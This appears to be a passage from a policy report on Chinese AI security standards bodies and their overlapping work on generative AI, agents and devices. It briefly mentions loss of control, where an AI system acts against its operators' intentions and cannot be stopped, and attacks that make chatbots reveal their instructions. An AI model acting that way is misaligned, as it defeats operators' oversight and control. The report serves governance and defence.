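According to CCSA's summary of the talk, security probes, apparently by Liu's company, showed that exposure to risk grows step by step from the infrastructure up to the applications and takes more varied forms. CCSA gave no figures and did not explain how the company measured exposure.

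The claim is plausible as a description of where attackers can get in. Few outsiders can access an operator's AI servers, but anyone can type a question into its customer-service chatbot. The chatbot also inherits the weaknesses of everything below it, so tampering with the model or the data can make it give bad answers even if its own code has no flaws.

But an attack on a less exposed layer can do more damage. A thief who copies the model, or an intruder who controls the servers, can harm every application that depends on them, while a flaw in one chatbot may affect only that chatbot. An operator that spent its security budget in proportion to exposure could leave the lower layers too weak. TC8's experience is mostly with those layers, since its graded protection standards cover networks, cloud platforms and data. If Liu is right, the committee has most to add in the upper layers.

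Liu proposed a defence that combines early warning of risks, technical detection and emergency response. In the chatbot example, early warning might mean learning that attackers have found a new way to make such systems reveal their instructions. Detection would look for attempts to use this method, and the response might be to take the chatbot offline or block certain requests. All three help once a service exists and is under threat. CCSA's summary does not mention measures during a model's development, such as checking training data or training the model to refuse dangerous requests, though Liu may have discussed them.

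Liu has a commercial interest in this argument. Tianyi Security Technology sells security services, and a security company can sell warning, detection and response to firms already using AI. Tianyi would benefit from a standard that required such services, so the lack of published measurements is a weakness. The argument could still be right, and an operator's security company probably sees more real attacks than most.

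### Attack, leakage and loss of control

The scope statements for the standards above deal mainly with personal information, altered images, marks that someone might remove, and attacks on shared training. None of them mentions loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. They also don't mention harmful content, although the national standards on generative AI cover it. The scope statements are only a few sentences long, so a full text could include a clause on loss of control, such as a requirement for a manual override, but loss of control is unlikely to be a main subject of any of these standards.

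Automated driving is the partial exception. A standard that prevents an attacker from taking over the steering also keeps the driver from losing control of the car in that way, but it would not help if the system misjudged a situation by itself.

The question matters more for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. MIIT's draft plan of March 2025 has five projects on agents, including one on how several agents work together, but they belong to the ministry's AI committee. The companies that employ TC8's vice-chairs are working on agent security outside TC8. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) reports that China Telecom, Huawei, Ant Group and other organisations released a white paper on agent risks and governance in September 2025. CCSA's account of the plenary two months later does not mention that white paper.

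### Testing

The 2024 standards can be used for testing. YD/T 4984 and YD/T 4985 apply to outside testing bodies as well as developers, YD/T 4987 pairs its requirements with tests, and YD/T 4994 includes evaluation methods. A buyer could therefore ask for a test report from CAICT or another laboratory.

There is much less evidence that anyone tests AI products against security standards. None of CCSA's accounts of TC8's 2025 meetings mentions such a test. The nearest example is CCSA's scheme for databases, which had issued 32 certificates by July 2025. CAICT's tests under the scheme also cover vector databases, which AI services often use to find documents relevant to a question, and agents that help run databases. But CCSA describes these as tests of basic performance, so a certificate would not show that an agent could resist an attack.

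Security testing may come sooner for connected vehicles than for AI agents. TF2 worked on a draft standard for sites that test the network and data security of connected vehicles at its January 2025 meeting, where it also discussed automated driving. China Telecom, China Mobile, Vivo and CAICT support ITU-T's report *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*, which is due in December 2027.

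## Other committees writing AI security standards since 2024

Most of the AI security standards TC8's members are likely to encounter come from other committees. Operators, equipment makers and internet companies also sit on several of these committees, so the same firms often help write standards for more than one committee.

### MIIT's AI committee

MIIT published its plan for an AI standards committee on 1 July 2024 and invited comments (CCSA, 2024). The committee would cover general foundations, supporting technology such as datasets and hardware, models, operation, and security governance. Under the plan, security governance includes risk prevention, the ethics of science and technology, data security and information security. TC8's name has included both data security and information security, so the new committee's planned scope overlaps with TC8's where AI is involved.

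China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced its AI standardisation committee in December 2024. The committee's 41 members included executives from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and the head of Huawei's standardisation department, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* dates the first meeting to 27 December. A year later the committee had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, and 88 standards had passed review in those groups, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

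The committee probably inherited at least one AI project from CCSA, although neither the ministry's plan nor CCSA's account of it mentions a transfer. At the end of 2025, the committee announced a forthcoming standard on testing robots and other AI systems with bodies. The project's number, 2024-1328T-YD, dates from 2024, and the committee first met four days before the end of that year, so another body very likely started the work. CCSA is the obvious candidate because the project carries the code for communications.

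CCSA also has an AI committee, TC602, founded in March 2018 to promote AI standards across industries. In July 2025 TC602 and the ministry's committee met in the same week. CCSA's chair, Wen Ku, who also advises the ministry's committee, said in a speech that the two reviewed standards jointly at an early stage and had a clear division of responsibilities. From SESEC's description, TC602 does early research and builds links between industries, while the ministry's committee writes and revises industry standards. In SESEC's report of the speech, Wen did not mention TC8.

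MIIT also assigned AI standards to a second drafting body, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). In June 2024 MIIT proposed twelve AI projects and put CESI in charge of all of them, including one on detecting faked voices. MIIT's draft plan of March 2025 put the new committee in charge of the AI projects for communications and CESI in charge of eleven AI projects under the code for electronics.

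### YD/T 6931 and the new AI series

The ministry's January 2026 list, *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, has fifteen standards whose titles begin with "artificial intelligence" and a category. Nine are in "key foundational technology", and only YD/T 6931-2026 is in "security governance". That standard covers services that detect AI-generated images, and sets requirements for what such a service can detect, how the operator manages it and how well it performs. A company that buys a detection service can use the standard to decide whether to accept the service.

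The list does not name the body responsible for YD/T 6931. MIIT's AI committee is the most likely one, because its scope includes security governance and the title follows the same pattern as its projects from March 2025. But the title alone is weak evidence, because CESI's projects use the same categories. These closely follow the divisions in a national guide to AI standards that MIIT and three other bodies issued in 2024. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows "safety and governance" as one of the guide's seven parts. CCSA's committee on phones has also discussed a draft with "AI" and "security governance" in its title. The title of YD/T 7117-2026, on federated learning, is similarly weak evidence of which body is responsible for it.

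Security is a minor part of the rest of the series. YD/T 6925-2026 covers AI agents' basic abilities, planning, memory, tool use and task execution, and the ministry's summary mentions no limits on what an agent may do. YD/T 6932-2026, on running models, includes risk control and monitoring, partly so that a company notices when a model's service gets worse.

### TC260 and the national standard on generative AI

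TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, began writing AI security standards before the ministry's committee existed. In February 2024 it published a technical document on generative AI, which it then developed into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's drafters translate *anquan* as "security" in the English title, but CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) mostly uses "safety", because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

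GB/T 45654 applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement, and unreliable answers from services such as medical advice. Providers must address these risks at three stages.

The first is training data. The provider samples each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection, with the same limit, and filters everything before training. It also needs people's consent to use their personal information.

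The provider then tests the model, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The reference method uses a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the provider updates every month. A provider that asked 2,000 questions once each could pass with 200 bad answers. Because the questions target the risks, ordinary users would presumably see a smaller share of bad answers. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive.

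Once the service is running, the provider must monitor inputs for attacks, employ enough people to monitor output quality, and accept complaints. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the control is in a menu. A few requirements are of the kind TC8 usually writes, such as checking the model for backdoors and separating the computers used for training from those that serve users.

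This is a recommended standard, but the government uses it to support the filing and registration of AI services, so providers can't easily ignore it. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

China Mobile, a China Telecom security company and Huawei's cloud business helped draft GB/T 45654. CESI, which runs TC260's secretariat, is the first drafter listed, and CAICT is not listed.

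TC260 set up a working group for AI security, WG9, at its meetings in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs it. SESEC counted 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. The group's first agenda included proposals on government use of large models, code generation, safe training text and the detection of AI-generated content, and drafts on minors and on grading the security of AI applications.

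WG9 is also working on two mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human companionship, and the group's leaders expect it to be approved for publication in April 2027. The other covers AI agents and matters more to TC8's members because China Mobile leads the drafting. It follows an agent from design to maintenance and includes identity and permission checks, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and an emergency shutdown. These provisions address loss of control much more directly than the published summaries of the industry standards do. Some of those consulted object that "agent" has no clear definition, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The objection about definitions is the strongest, since a company has to know whether a mandatory standard applies to its product.

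TC8's chair, Fang Binxing, spoke at the Zhuhai plenary on "An Insurance-Like Behavioral Constraint for AI Agents", according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The agenda doesn't list Fang's post at TC8, so the talk is evidence of a personal link between TC8 and TC260, but not of joint work.

### TC11 and AI on phones

CCSA's TC11 covers mobile apps and devices. On 15 April 2026 its terminal group met in Yichang to discuss a draft industry standard on the security of AI devices, which a CAICT laboratory is writing. The draft covers models, agents, the environment they run in, and data. Its requirements include security for models that a phone fine-tunes locally, identity checks and access control for agents, and isolation of AI accelerator chips, according to CAICT (2026).

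Apple, Samsung, Honor, OPPO, Tencent and others commented on the draft's definitions, its balance between security and convenience, and which company is responsible for each security function. They also asked how the draft would fit with other standards. The question is reasonable because GB/T 45654 already requires a security module, safety logs and regular updates when a provider puts a model on a device, and TC260's mandatory standard will cover agents on phones, computers and watches.

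### The international side

ITU-T Study Group 17 writes the ITU's security recommendations. China Mobile and CAICT support its project *Security control methods for data of large language models* (X.scm-llm, 2026), which is meant to describe threats such as data leaks and theft, and ways to control them. The project was prompted partly by the fact that a model can memorise its training data. China Mobile, CAICT and Alibaba support another project, *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (X.seg-AI, 2026), which is meant to give indicators and test methods for an AI system's data, model and environment. The ITU registered both projects on 2 April 2026, and both are due in early 2028.

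The ITU's entries for the two projects do not mention CCSA or TC8. China Mobile was already working on the second subject in November 2025, when it submitted the *4th Revised baseline text for draft technical report ITU-T XSTR.se-ai* (2025). Chinese members can evidently bring AI security work to the ITU in their own names, and may not need a TC8 standard first.

The best-documented link to TC8 is a talk that its vice-chair, Feng Yunbo of Huawei, gave at the committee's plenary in November 2025. Feng described Study Group 17 alongside other international, European and American standards bodies, and analysed the rivalry between the United States and Europe. Feng also made five suggestions for China's part in international security standards. CCSA named two of them, an overall strategy and better working arrangements, which suggest that Feng thought China's efforts needed better coordination.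 The following spring, TC260 set up a study group to track international standards and help Chinese proposals. This is roughly what Feng recommended, though SESEC does not connect the two.

### One operator's service

Suppose an operator trains a large model partly on transcripts of customer calls. It offers the model to the public as a chatbot, rents it to businesses, and adds an agent to its phone app that can change a customer's tariff. These are some of the standards that could apply:

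| Part of the service | Standard or draft | Committee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' call data | YD/T 3802-2025 | Probably TC8 | Numbered |
| Public cloud that hosts the model | YD/T 3157-2016 | Plausibly TC8 | Numbered |
| Training data and the chatbot's answers | GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260 | In force |
| Platform for business customers | YD/T 6923-2026 | Probably MIIT's AI committee | Numbered |
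| Agent in the app | Basic requirements for agent applications | TC260 | Mandatory standard in preparation |
| AI functions built into phones | Security of AI devices | TC11 | Comment draft, April 2026 |

The standards in the first and third rows complement each other. The operator would grade the transcripts and restrict who can open them under YD/T 3802, then check that customers had consented to training and remove illegal content under GB/T 45654. For the agent, the operator might have to ask the customer to confirm a new tariff if the final mandatory standard treats such a change as high-risk.

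An operator would have to compare four documents to design one set of parental controls. GB/T 45654 requires the operator to let guardians limit a child's time on a service meant for minors. YD/T 6618-2025 covers addiction, content and data for minors across telecoms and the internet, according to *23项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*. The Cybersecurity Association of China has issued a voluntary standard, *Cybersecurity technology — Guidelines for providing generative artificial intelligence services to minors* (2025), and TC260's WG9 is drafting another.

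### Telecom standards and overlap

The best argument for separate telecom standards is that GB/T 45654 covers only services to the public. It doesn't apply when an operator uses a model to find faults in its own network or change equipment settings, though a mistake there could cut off millions of customers. YD/T 6928-2026 covers AI platforms for running communication networks, but the ministry's list doesn't show whether it includes security, because the summary given for it belongs to a different standard, on software that analyses opinions. Even for public services used in critical infrastructure, GB/T 45654 only requires protection that suits the risk and the setting. A committee with telecom expertise could specify what that means for a 5G core.

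Liu Ziqian's account of the layers of an AI service supports the same view. But CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) argues that AI risks take more varied forms than network and data risks, are harder to test for, and are not well suited to traditional management methods. If so, TC8 can't simply extend its older standards to models.

One objection is that too many committees already cover the same ground. SESEC sees possible competition between MIIT's AI committee and SC42, the national AI standards committee under the market regulator. Detection of AI-generated content is one example of overlap. YD/T 6931 covers images, CESI has had a project on faked voices, TC260 has proposed a general guide, and Alibaba and MIIT support ITU's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence-generated content detection*. The market regulator's rules for standards in its own sector do not allow an industry standard where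 a recommended national one exists, or where the requirements cut across sectors. Those rules do not appear to bind MIIT, but under the same principle YD/T 6931 would be hard to justify once TC260's guide became a national standard.

Zheng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures*, find that work on generative AI is still at an early stage and that there are clearly too few standards for the technology and its uses. They also want the parties to pool their efforts. Their finding is compatible with the complaint about overlap, because several committees can write standards on detection while none covers an agent inside an operator's network.

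The committees' standards overlap in subject, but so far there is no evidence that their requirements contradict each other. Companies such as China Mobile and Huawei take part in several of the committees and can spot contradictions early, but they have to send people to all the meetings. Smaller firms that can't are more likely to discover a conflict only when they have to comply.
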